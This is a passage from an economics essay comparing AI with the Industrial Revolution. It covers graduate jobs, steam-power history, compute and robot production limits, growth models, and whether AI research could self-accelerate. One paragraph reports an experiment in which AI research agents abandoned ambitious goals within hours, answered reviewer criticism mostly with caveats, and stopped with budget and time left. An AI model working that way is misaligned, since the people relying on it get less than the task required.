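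Unemployment among graduates shows no such effect so far. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examines national survey data from June to August 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not actively looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not change the conclusion.

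A 19% gap in exposed jobs is compatible with steady graduate unemployment if young people who can't get those jobs take others. The growth of about 10% in less exposed jobs fits this explanation, although the payroll data do not follow individuals between jobs. If so, young people could still find other work in the summer of 2026. The new jobs may pay less or make less use of a degree, which unemployment figures do not measure.

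Employers' plans suggest which tasks they still want people to do. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for more entry-level work. They described the work to some managers as standardised and to others as requiring judgement and knowledge of the context. Managers given the second description were less willing to use AI instead of hiring someone, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale.

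Rost and Stephany had predicted that managers would want more experienced workers to supervise AI. On average, the managers surveyed instead expected AI to reduce hiring of both experienced workers and beginners over the next two years, with a larger reduction for beginners. These are stated intentions from a sample that overrepresents large firms, and a manager's idea of what AI can do may be out of date within a year.

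## Copying software and building physical capital

In 1800, a British mill owner who wanted more steam power had to buy another engine and find someone who could operate it, whereas a firm that wants a second copy of an AI system needs only a computer to run it on. People often attribute this difference to AI being software that costs almost nothing to copy, but that explanation is imprecise because people could copy industrial designs too.

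The design of James Watt's improved steam engine, patented in 1769, was as non-rival as a computer program. Some foundries used it without permission, and Kanefsky mentions in *Steam Engine Building in the Eighteenth Century* that Watt's firm pursued them for piracy. The physical engine was harder to copy. Several firms usually supplied the cylinder, gearing, woodwork and boiler, and an erector assembled them on site, which was often difficult. Each engine took a skilled person's time, and every new erector had to learn the trade from scratch.

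An AI model's skill is in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Copying the file that holds them copies the skill too, so the new copy needs compute but no apprenticeship. Human experience can't be copied this way. When Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, lectured at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in October 2026, he listed "There is one of me" among his credentials. In Clark (2026), *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, he adds that it took him almost 40 years to build the experience to give the speech. Designs were already non-rival in the Industrial Revolution, and AI makes skill non-rival too, while equipment remains rival in both cases.

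### The slow build-up of steam power

The best long series for British steam power comes from John Kanefsky's 1979 thesis. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts 2003) reproduces it. The last column below gives steam power's average doubling time since the date in the row above.

| Year | Steam (horsepower) | Water (horsepower) | Doubling time of steam power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | – |
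| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | 14 years |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | 14 years |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | 11 years |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | 17 years |

These figures are approximate. Kanefsky warns that few reliable records survive of the power early engines actually delivered. He later estimated that the engines in use in 1870 supplied only 1,668,000 horsepower, which would lengthen the doubling time between 1830 and 1870 to about 12 years.

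Steam power did not match water power until 1830, when steam engines made up about 1.5% of Britain's capital stock. Crafts used growth accounting to estimate how many percentage points a year the engines added to the growth of output per worker.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
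| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Crafts estimated the contribution of additional steam engines by multiplying the growth of steam power per worker by the share of national income that went to the engines' owners. From 1800 to 1830, steam power per worker grew by 3.9% a year and the income share was 0.4%, for a contribution of 0.016 percentage points. From 1850 to 1870, growth was only moderately faster, at 5.2%, but the share had tripled to 1.2%, for a contribution of 0.06 points. Cheaper power added another 0.06. Steam contributed more after 1850 largely because engines already made up a larger part of the economy. In the published version of the study, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004), Crafts places steam's peak impact about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

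The slow build-up does not show that Britain would have industrialised much faster if engines had been free to copy. According to Crafts's figures for a textile mill near cheap coal, an engine cost £60 per horsepower to buy in 1830 and about £20 per horsepower a year to own and run. If interest and wear came to 10% of the purchase price, they made up £6 of that £20. A free engine would still have cost over £14 per horsepower a year, mainly for coal and labour. By 1850, improvements had cut the full yearly cost to about £13 per horsepower, slightly less than a free engine would have cost to run in 1830.

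Early engines also burned a lot of coal. Engines before Watt's needed 30 pounds of coal for work that his did with 12.5 pounds and the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century did with 5. High-pressure steam wasn't profitable in textile mills until a better boiler was invented in the early 1840s, and water power remained cheaper for many uses. Much of the delay in adopting steam came from waiting for an engine worth copying. AI could face a similar delay, since a model that can't do a job well is of little use for that job however many copies a firm can run.

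### Running copies on the chips that trained them

Developers train a large model on many thousands of chips for weeks or months. When training ends, the same chips can run it. Two rules of thumb show roughly how many copies they can support. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, while training takes about six, because the computer must also work out how to correct the parameters. Chips that trained a model on D tokens in T days can therefore generate

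tokens per day = 3 × u × D / T

Here u is the rate at which the chips do useful work when running the model, as a fraction of their rate in training. The size of the model cancels out because a larger model needs more chips to train in the same time, and those additional chips are enough to run it.

If developers train a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days, and the chips then work at half their training rate, the chips can generate 450 billion tokens a day. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) offers two ways to convert tokens into workers. The first is based on the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The second is based on the number of tokens OpenAI's GPT-5 needed for software tasks that take a person an hour. It needed 100,000 to 1 million, or 800,000 to 8 million for a day's work.

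| Tokens per human workday | Workers in the 30-trillion-token example | Workers at OpenAI's estimated output in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 240,000 | 1.9 million | 79 million |
| 800,000 | 560,000 | 24 million |
| 8 million | 56,000 | 2.4 million |

The last column uses Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 generated about 19 trillion tokens a day, on hardware equivalent to 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI combined the two conversions to get an estimate of 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The count applies only to tasks AI could already do, and Epoch AI does not claim that OpenAI could have filled 7 million jobs.

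Dividing the same computing capacity by the brain's estimated 10^15 operations a second gives about 116,000 workers, some 60 times fewer than the token-based count. Erdil and Besiroglu's price of $15,000 for an AI worker uses that estimate of the brain. If the token-based count also held for AI able to do whole jobs, the price would be far lower and the case for explosive growth much stronger. But that count covers only tasks GPT-5 could do, and the rest may take far more computation.

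Companies already run many copies of an AI model at once. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in August 2026 around 30,000 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, were working at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The company analysed more than a billion agent decisions from that month. If all of them came from these agents, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds, day and night. Ghaffary gives a slightly higher number, over 30,000, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. People still supervised the work, and the figure does not measure how much each agent accomplished, so the agents should not be counted as 30,000 engineers. The figure does show that a company can run tens of thousands of copies of one model without training each separately.

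The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has also fallen quickly. In their report in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* (2026), Luke Emberson and David Roodman tracked this cost on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 it has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Crafts's estimates imply that the real cost of steam power took 150 years, from 1760 to 1910, to fall by a similar factor (12- to 15-fold).

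A 13-fold fall in price can come from cheaper chips and lower profit margins as well as from software that runs more copies per chip, so the same chips may not be able to run 13 times as many copies. Customers may also spend the savings on a more capable model that uses more compute, and the number of copies may then not rise at all. Still, better software can enlarge the AI workforce without any new equipment, because developers can install a more efficient program on chips they already own. Steam engines similarly improved by using less coal, but mill owners usually had to replace or rebuild an engine to benefit.

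### Chips, memory and power

Once existing chips are busy, running another copy of an AI model requires another chip. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s in late 2025 and used 44% of them to run models. The company's spending on compute rose from $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. Spending that doubles in a year is growing about ten times as fast as British steam power did at its fastest, though Epoch AI cautions that this growth may slow. The difference arose because OpenAI obtained the money and chip makers had the capacity to supply it, not because software can be copied.

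Computation in the largest training runs has grown even faster, by about 4.5 times a year since 2010, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. This figure is less useful for estimating how many chips exist, because a developer can enlarge a training run by using more of its existing chips or running them for longer. The growth rate for 2022 to 2024 is also uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 11.8 times a year.

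Memory limits the number of copies too. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, needs 13 H100s just to store those parameters. Many agents can share those chips, but each needs more memory to keep track of its own work. When agents handle long texts, the limit is usually how fast the chips can read from memory rather than how fast they can calculate.

All of this equipment needs electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 1.1 million of them would need about 770 megawatts, the output of a large power station, not counting cooling. Newer chips do more work per watt, but better chips also give developers a reason to buy more of them.

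The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic thinks shortages of energy and chips are unlikely to slow AI progress, because progress shows no sign of flattening so far. That is weak evidence about the years ahead, since a delayed power line or chip plant has no effect on progress until developers have used up their existing capacity. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit on its research as other bottlenecks shrink.

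The chip business is already large enough to distort national statistics. In another report from Epoch AI, Isabel Juniewicz and her colleagues estimate that official figures understate US economic growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income that Nvidia generates in the country. The gap could reach two points by 2028. This income comes from designing and selling chips, so it is weak evidence of how much AI has raised productivity elsewhere.

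### Robots and the factories that make them

AI that does physical work also needs a robot for each task under way. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how quickly manufacturers could increase production if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They start from 2025 production and its trend since 2022.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of production |
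|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |

The humanoid trend is the least reliable, because it starts from very few robots and most buyers want them for research or marketing. Production of established products grows more slowly, but a sudden increase in demand can speed it up. American production of fighter planes grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before wartime mobilisation and 2.8 a year afterwards. Synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry, even with enormous government funding.

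With unlimited funding, a new robot factory would take about 6 to 9 months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting a car plant could take 6 to 10 months. The scarcest components are reducers, gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. In Denain and Rivière's calculation, a typical humanoid needs six reducers of one type, and the world makes about 3 million of these a year. So even if no other industry bought any, manufacturers could build only 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the number they made in 2025. This limit can rise, since making reducers requires less precision than making chips. Denain and Rivière think a boom could increase output 10- to 30-fold.

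They think that if demand jumped at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million. Billions of people do physical work, and even if manufacturers made 10 million humanoids in 2030 and doubled production every year after that, the total built would not pass one billion until 2036, including any that had worn out.

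Better software can help before then, because manufacturers can send a new skill to every robot already in use. Good software also lets some robots do precise work with simple grippers. But a robot vacuum cleaner cannot lay bricks, however good the model controlling it is. Denain and Rivière also assume that people run the factories. They leave out robots that build robots, which would speed up production once enough were at work.

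### How fast automated industry could double

Binder's forecast that output would double roughly every year includes robots that build robots. To estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow, he uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. With these tables, he can trace the steel, electricity and machinery needed to expand every industry together. In Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth*, he says that the calculation is for an economy in which labour is free, and that the result holds even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

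A version with a single industry shows what such a result requires:

growth = s/k − d

Here k is the capital needed to produce $1 of annual output, after subtracting the cost of materials, s is the share of output that firms reinvest, and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. The table shows how many years output takes to double if firms reinvest continuously and d is 10%.

| Capital per $1 of yearly output | 20% reinvested | 50% reinvested | 90% reinvested |
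|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 6.9 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| $2 | never | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| $3 | never | 10.4 | 3.5 |

To double every year, this economy would have to produce a lot with little capital and reinvest most of its output. The earlier example with human workers had $3 of capital for each $1 of yearly output and invested 20% of output. Free labour does not close that gap unless machines also run for more hours or cost less, or investment replaces consumption. But much of a rich country's capital is housing, which an economy of robots would not need to double. Binder's forecast is for physical output, so it is compatible with slower growth in many services.

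Construction time lowers the growth rate because firms have to pay for a factory before it produces anything. In the fastest case in the table, output doubles in about 10 months. If new capital took nine months to build, output would double in about 16 months, and if it took two years to build, output would double in two years. Chinese construction times would therefore still allow very fast growth, but Western ones would roughly halve the rate.

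Depreciation is less of an obstacle in an economy that reinvests so much. Raising annual depreciation from 10% to 30% lengthens the fastest doubling time only from 10 to 14 months. Binder argues that cheap, disposable infrastructure would even be preferable in a fast-growing economy. Suppose a building that lasts 30 years costs $100 and one that lasts five costs $60. In an economy that doubles every year, the $40 saved on the cheaper building grows to $1,280 in five years, enough to replace the building 21 times. At 3% growth, the $40 grows to only $46, and the longer-lasting building would have been the better choice.

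Binder also argues that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier. Even so, repeated doubling would soon use up existing suppliers' spare capacity. Denain and Rivière calculate that building a million humanoids a year would take less than 0.1% of the cameras that factories make now. After ten more doublings, robot makers would be building a billion humanoids a year and could need nearly all of today's camera output. Mines, refineries and component makers would then have to double their output as quickly as robot factories, and robot production could grow only as fast as its slowest essential supplier.

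In *The industrial explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect growth to accelerate as robot technology improves. They think the number of robots will probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. If the number of robots initially doubles in a year, a thousandfold increase would take two years at the fast end of that range and seven and a half at the slow end, compared with ten years without any acceleration.

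One reader on the forum LessWrong objected that Davidson and Hadshar may have underestimated how much energy limits a self-replicating factory powered by solar panels. If a panel takes a year to produce as much energy as went into making it, and the factory uses half its electricity to make more panels, its energy supply takes at least about 17 months to double. Faster robots would not shorten that time, though more efficient panels or other sources of energy could.

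Fast industrial growth after full automation is plausible, but the annual doubling depends on reinvestment, construction times and supply chains, which nobody has observed without human labour. Erdil and Besiroglu list physical bottlenecks among the main open questions about explosive growth and conclude that high confidence in it is unwarranted for now.

### How much time copying saves

Suppose the stock of equipment doubles every D years, and a new skill appears that this equipment can use. AI developers can copy the skill onto all of it almost immediately. If each piece of equipment instead needed a human operator who trained for T years after it arrived, the number of skilled operators would always equal the stock of equipment T years earlier. Copying would then put AI ahead by a factor of

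2^(T/D)

Copying software has a level effect. It lets a new skill spread faster through the existing stock of physical capital, but it can make that stock grow faster only indirectly, when builders of chip plants, power stations or robots were short of the copied skill.

| Time for equipment to double | Advantage from skipping five years of training |
|---|---|
| 11 years (British steam, 1830–1870) | 1.4 times |
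| 3 years | 3.2 times |
| 1 year | 32 times |

Engines arrived slowly enough in Britain for people to learn to run them, so operators who needed no training would have made only a modest difference. If equipment doubles every year, it grows 32-fold during five years of training, and AI that skips the training could use all of it immediately. That is probably an upper limit on the advantage, since firms expecting a boom could start training people before the equipment arrived. But the advantage would return with each new skill. If a better method appeared every year and people took five years to learn it, they would always be five methods behind, while AI developers could update every copy as soon as the new method was ready.

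## Invention by people and invention by AI

Machines in the Industrial Revolution helped with invention only indirectly, by making other machines cheaper and better. Steam engines drained the mines that supplied their coal, and machine tools cut the parts for more accurate machine tools. But people had to think of every improvement, so the supply of inventors limited how fast technology could advance. AI that does research could relax this limit, because better software would let the same chips do more research. Whether progress would then keep speeding up depends on how quickly useful ideas become harder to find.

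### Research effort and the difficulty of ideas

Economists describe invention with an idea production function:

growth of A = k × R^m × A^(−b)

Here A is the level of technology, R is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent m is usually between zero and one, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. It is different from the b in earlier formulas. With b at 0.5, the same research effort produces half as much growth once A has quadrupled.

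If research effort stays constant, growth therefore slows. For growth to stay steady, effort has to rise just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty, which gives

growth of A = (m/b) × growth of R

The ratio m/b is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. Bloom and colleagues estimate it at 0.32 for the US economy. American research productivity (growth per unit of research effort) halves every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort in that time, an increase of about 5.3% a year, to keep productivity growing at a steady 1.7% a year (0.32 × 5.3). Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that industries from agriculture to semiconductors also need ever more research to keep growing steadily.

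The formula gives a rough estimate of how much the supply of inventors limited Britain's growth. England's population grew by about 1% a year after 1740. If the number of inventors grew at the same rate and the modern ratio applied, productivity would have grown by about 0.3% a year, close to what Crafts found for the decades before 1830. The match is partly luck, since early inventors had easier problems and the share of people who invented things probably changed. But with a ratio this low, even if the number of inventors had grown twice as fast, annual productivity growth would have been only a third of a percentage point higher.

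### Research by software on fixed compute

Now suppose AI can do all the research needed to improve AI software, and the number of chips is fixed. Let A be the efficiency of the software. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort is proportional to A. Replacing R with c × A gives

growth of A = k × c^m × A^(m−b)

In the software feedback loop, progress accelerates as the software improves, even without more chips or people, if m/b > 1. Doubling research effort must then more than double efficiency, which in turn more than doubles research effort in the next round.

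The table takes m = 0.6 and assumes that the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months.

| m/b | Second doubling (months) | Fifth doubling (months) | Tenth doubling (months) | Time for all ten (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 13.8 | 20.9 | 41.8 | 20.2 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 10.4 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 5.8 |

If the ratio is 0.75, progress slows down even when AI does all the research. An intelligence explosion follows only if the ratio exceeds one, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to one. With a ratio of 1.5, the formula gives infinite efficiency after less than eight years, but real software would reach some limit first. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its use of the chip.

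A ratio below one still allows a large burst of progress. If automation suddenly multiplied research effort by ten, growth would jump fourfold (10^0.6 ≈ 4). With a ratio of 0.75, growth would then slow with each doubling of the software's efficiency, but it would take roughly five years to fall back to its old rate, and by then the software would be about a thousand times as efficient.

Rapid progress is also possible without a self-sustaining loop. Doubling k halves every doubling time in the table but leaves the ratio unchanged. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point with a "reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. A system can cross the threshold for a self-sustaining loop before progress visibly accelerates, and rising difficulty can later push it back below. The speed of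 recent AI progress is therefore poor evidence about whether the loop is self-sustaining.

### Estimates of the ratio

Researchers estimate m/b by dividing the growth in software efficiency by the growth in research effort over the same years. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson did so in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* and concluded that the loop could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated AI research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares his estimate with theirs and with results from three other teams: Davidson and Thomas Houlden; Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho; and Ho and Parker Whitfill.

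| Source | Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

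All of the central estimates are well above the 0.32 for the whole US economy, a good reason to think that a loop in AI software would be stronger than one in most industries. The estimates do not establish that the loop would accelerate, because only one range lies entirely above 1 and the others all include 1.

The largest source of uncertainty in Tadepalli's calculation is the growth rate of efficiency. In his central estimates, efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, or 1.33 doublings, while the staff of leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold, or 1.24 doublings. The ratio of doublings is 1.07. But his range for efficiency growth runs from about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year, which by itself would move the ratio from 0.5 to 2.3. He calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the loop accelerates, more than knowing all his other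 inputs together.

Whether the ratio is above or below one makes little difference over the first few doublings. With m at 0.6 and a first doubling in 12 months, five doublings take 6 years at the chess estimate of 0.83 and 4.4 years at the computer vision estimate of 1.2. The gap becomes wide only later, when the software may be approaching its limits.

### Compute for experiments

AI research needs compute as well as researchers, but the simple loop includes only the researchers. AI companies test ideas by training models, which takes a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs of released models. If the number of chips is fixed, AI researchers could multiply until they had far more ideas than they could test.

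In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that the answer depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between research compute and researchers' work, which they call cognitive labour.

| Elasticity | Condition for accelerating progress on fixed compute |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | m/b > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − w) × m/b > 1, where w is the weight of compute in research |
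| Below 1 | b < 0, meaning that ideas get easier to find |

When the elasticity is above one, careful thought can substitute for experiments, perhaps because researchers choose better experiments or learn as much from smaller ones. When it is below one, compute caps research effort. For example, with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, more cognitive labour can at most double research effort. With an elasticity below one, the loop could accelerate only if progress would also have accelerated with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

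Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years. If companies responded by using a lot more compute per researcher, the two are probably substitutes, and on this reading the estimated elasticity is 2.58. But the largest models also grew enormously, so an experiment close to the size of a leading model became more expensive. If the number of such experiments is what matters, the estimate is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

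Both estimates come from the same 27 observations, one for each company in each year, so these data can't settle the dispute. The compute figures are especially weak because Whitfill and Wu had a reported ratio of research to training compute for only one company in one year, and assumed it applied to every company in every year. If the assumed ratio were wrong by a constant factor, the estimates would not be biased, but if the true ratio changed over the decade, both could be wrong.

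In the intermediate case, where compute has half the weight in research, the threshold for m/b rises to 2, and none of the central estimates exceeds it. Counting compute as a research input also lowers Tadepalli's estimate, because he measures research effort by staff numbers alone. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues. If research compute grew at that rate and had half the weight, Tadepalli's ratio would fall from 1.07 to about 0.9.

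One reply is that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed number of chips can run more experiments. This holds if small experiments are informative, but not if researchers have to test ideas on models close in size to the largest ones, because more efficient software improves the leading models as much as it improves the experiments.

Past efficiency gains may also depend on growing training runs. Hans Gundlach and his colleagues, whose work Cunningham's group discusses, estimate that the efficiency of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, has grown about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some new methods help only when a developer trains a much larger model. If the number of chips stopped growing, those gains would eventually run out. With efficiency growing 1.5-fold a year,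 Tadepalli's ratio would be below 0.5. That ratio is probably too pessimistic for companies that already own very large stocks of chips, but it is a reason to treat the published ratios as optimistic for a loop on fixed compute.

Compute need not stay fixed for long. More capable AI earns more revenue, which companies can spend on chips and data to make the next models more capable. Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop to the software loop, and the two together can pass the threshold even when neither does alone. The economic loop is slower because companies have to build chip plants and power stations first.

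### More copies and a wider range of tasks

Another weakness of the simple loop is that it treats many poor researchers as equivalent to one good one. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, AI research consists of many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another. Software progress can make AI cheaper to run on tasks it can already do, which he calls efficiency, or let it do new tasks, which he calls capability.

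The loop needs enough improvement in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same computing power over more tasks without gaining any AI labour. Progress accelerates only if the efficiency ratio and the capability ratio both exceed one. The efficiency ratio is the 1.07 in the table above. The capability ratio compares the growth of research effort with the growth of its ceiling, the amount of research possible if AI were unlimited on the tasks it can do and people concentrated on the rest. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, halving the share of work that only people can do raises the ceiling about sixfold.

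Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to estimate how fast that share is shrinking. The horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes successfully half the time, and METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. The horizon of leading models has doubled every 131 days since 2023. In METR's collection of tasks, long tasks become rarer in a regular way, and each doubling of the horizon would automate about 60% of the work that remains for people. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to larger training runs, and estimates a capability ratio of 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. His other central figures would still give a ratio of about 1.35 if tasks could not substitute for one another at all.

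The capability estimate is less certain than it looks. It relies on 96 tasks that METR chose for testing, and nobody knows whether the tasks in AI research have a similar range of lengths. It also assumes that a task's difficulty depends on how long it takes. A two-week programming job that a computer can check may be much easier for AI than a two-hour decision about which research project to abandon.

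Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, which draw each uncertain number at random from a plausible range. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. His model also leaves out the limits that experiments and training runs impose, and including them would probably lower the share.

### AI's part in AI research in 2026

By Anthropic's own index, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains that AI leads when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, where collaborating means doing large parts of a task under close direction. It did none of the work fully autonomously.

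In *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, the Chinese news site IT之家 (2026) describes how Anthropic built the index. The company took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then studied how staff did each kind of work, and separate copies of Claude rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic weights the categories by staff time, according to Tadepalli, but has not published the ratings for individual categories, so outsiders can't check them. Having Claude judge its own contribution is an obvious weakness, though a constant bias would affect the change since February less than the index's level.

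AI can lead a large share of the work without making research much faster. If the tasks Claude led took people no time, and the staff moved to the other 74% of the work, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). People still supervise those tasks, which reduces the gain, though AI assistance with the rest of the work adds something. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that code review has become the constraint inside Anthropic, because Claude writes code faster than people can check it. At this stage AI research still resembles industrial invention in one important respect, since progress depends on the time of a limited number of skilled people.

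Spending on AI research assistants has risen steeply too. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. Over 250 working days, that would come to $150,000. Spending measures how much researchers use AI rather than how much it helps them, but a company is unlikely to spend so much on a tool its researchers find useless.

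Outside tests suggest that AI is much better at some parts of research than at others. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked the researchers who wrote two unpublished papers for their research questions and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 for AI use and additional funds for experiments, but no access to the papers. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work as they would a submission to a leading conference.

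The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like the human authors' but dismissed them based on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats. They stopped with more than half of the AI budget unused and hours remaining, although the papers had never passed the agents' own reviews.

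Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written what they were reading. Kapoor and his co-author Arvind Narayanan also expect slow adoption of AI, which may have influenced the design. But a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions, even with software built for it. The experiment is fairly good evidence that AI agents in mid-2026 could not reliably carry an open research project from question to answer, but much weaker evidence about the models released since then.

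AI has done better where a computer can score each attempt, though results vary here too. METR studied a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 82 improvements had sped up training 33-fold. It estimated, very roughly, that each further 1% gain took people 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, most of it spent on ideas that failed. The Decoder reports that six AI models made only small contributions when they started from an already highly optimised version. Kirgis and colleagues list other experiments in which AI agents beat human experts at similar tasks.

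AI's judgement may also be improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions in AI research, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. The two results are compatible, because choosing well at one point in someone else's project is easier than running a project for six days.

### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

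Cunningham and colleagues combine evidence of this kind in a calculation that doesn't assume full automation. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. They take m/b to be about one, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the loop to sustain itself, a gain of 4.5 points must therefore double research effort, or increase it by about 15% per point.

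They compare this threshold with what Anthropic's staff report. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. In a more recent survey, staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point. The gain would have had to be about ninefold to meet the threshold.

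The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would be only 2 to 4% per point. People are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and writing code faster speeds up only part of research. On current evidence, the loop is so far below the threshold that errors in the survey are unlikely to explain the gap.

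But the margin depends on m/b being close to one. Ho and Whitfill estimate a ratio of 1.89 for language models, which would lower the threshold to about 8%, and the fourfold gain would exceed that. Averages over 16 points also hide any recent change. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

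Another of their methods gives a more cautious answer. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers by the value of having better AI researchers rather than more of them. Older data put that value between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, companies would have to spend about half of their research budgets on running AI researchers to reach the 15% threshold. The current share is not public, but OpenAI's experience suggests that it can rise very quickly.

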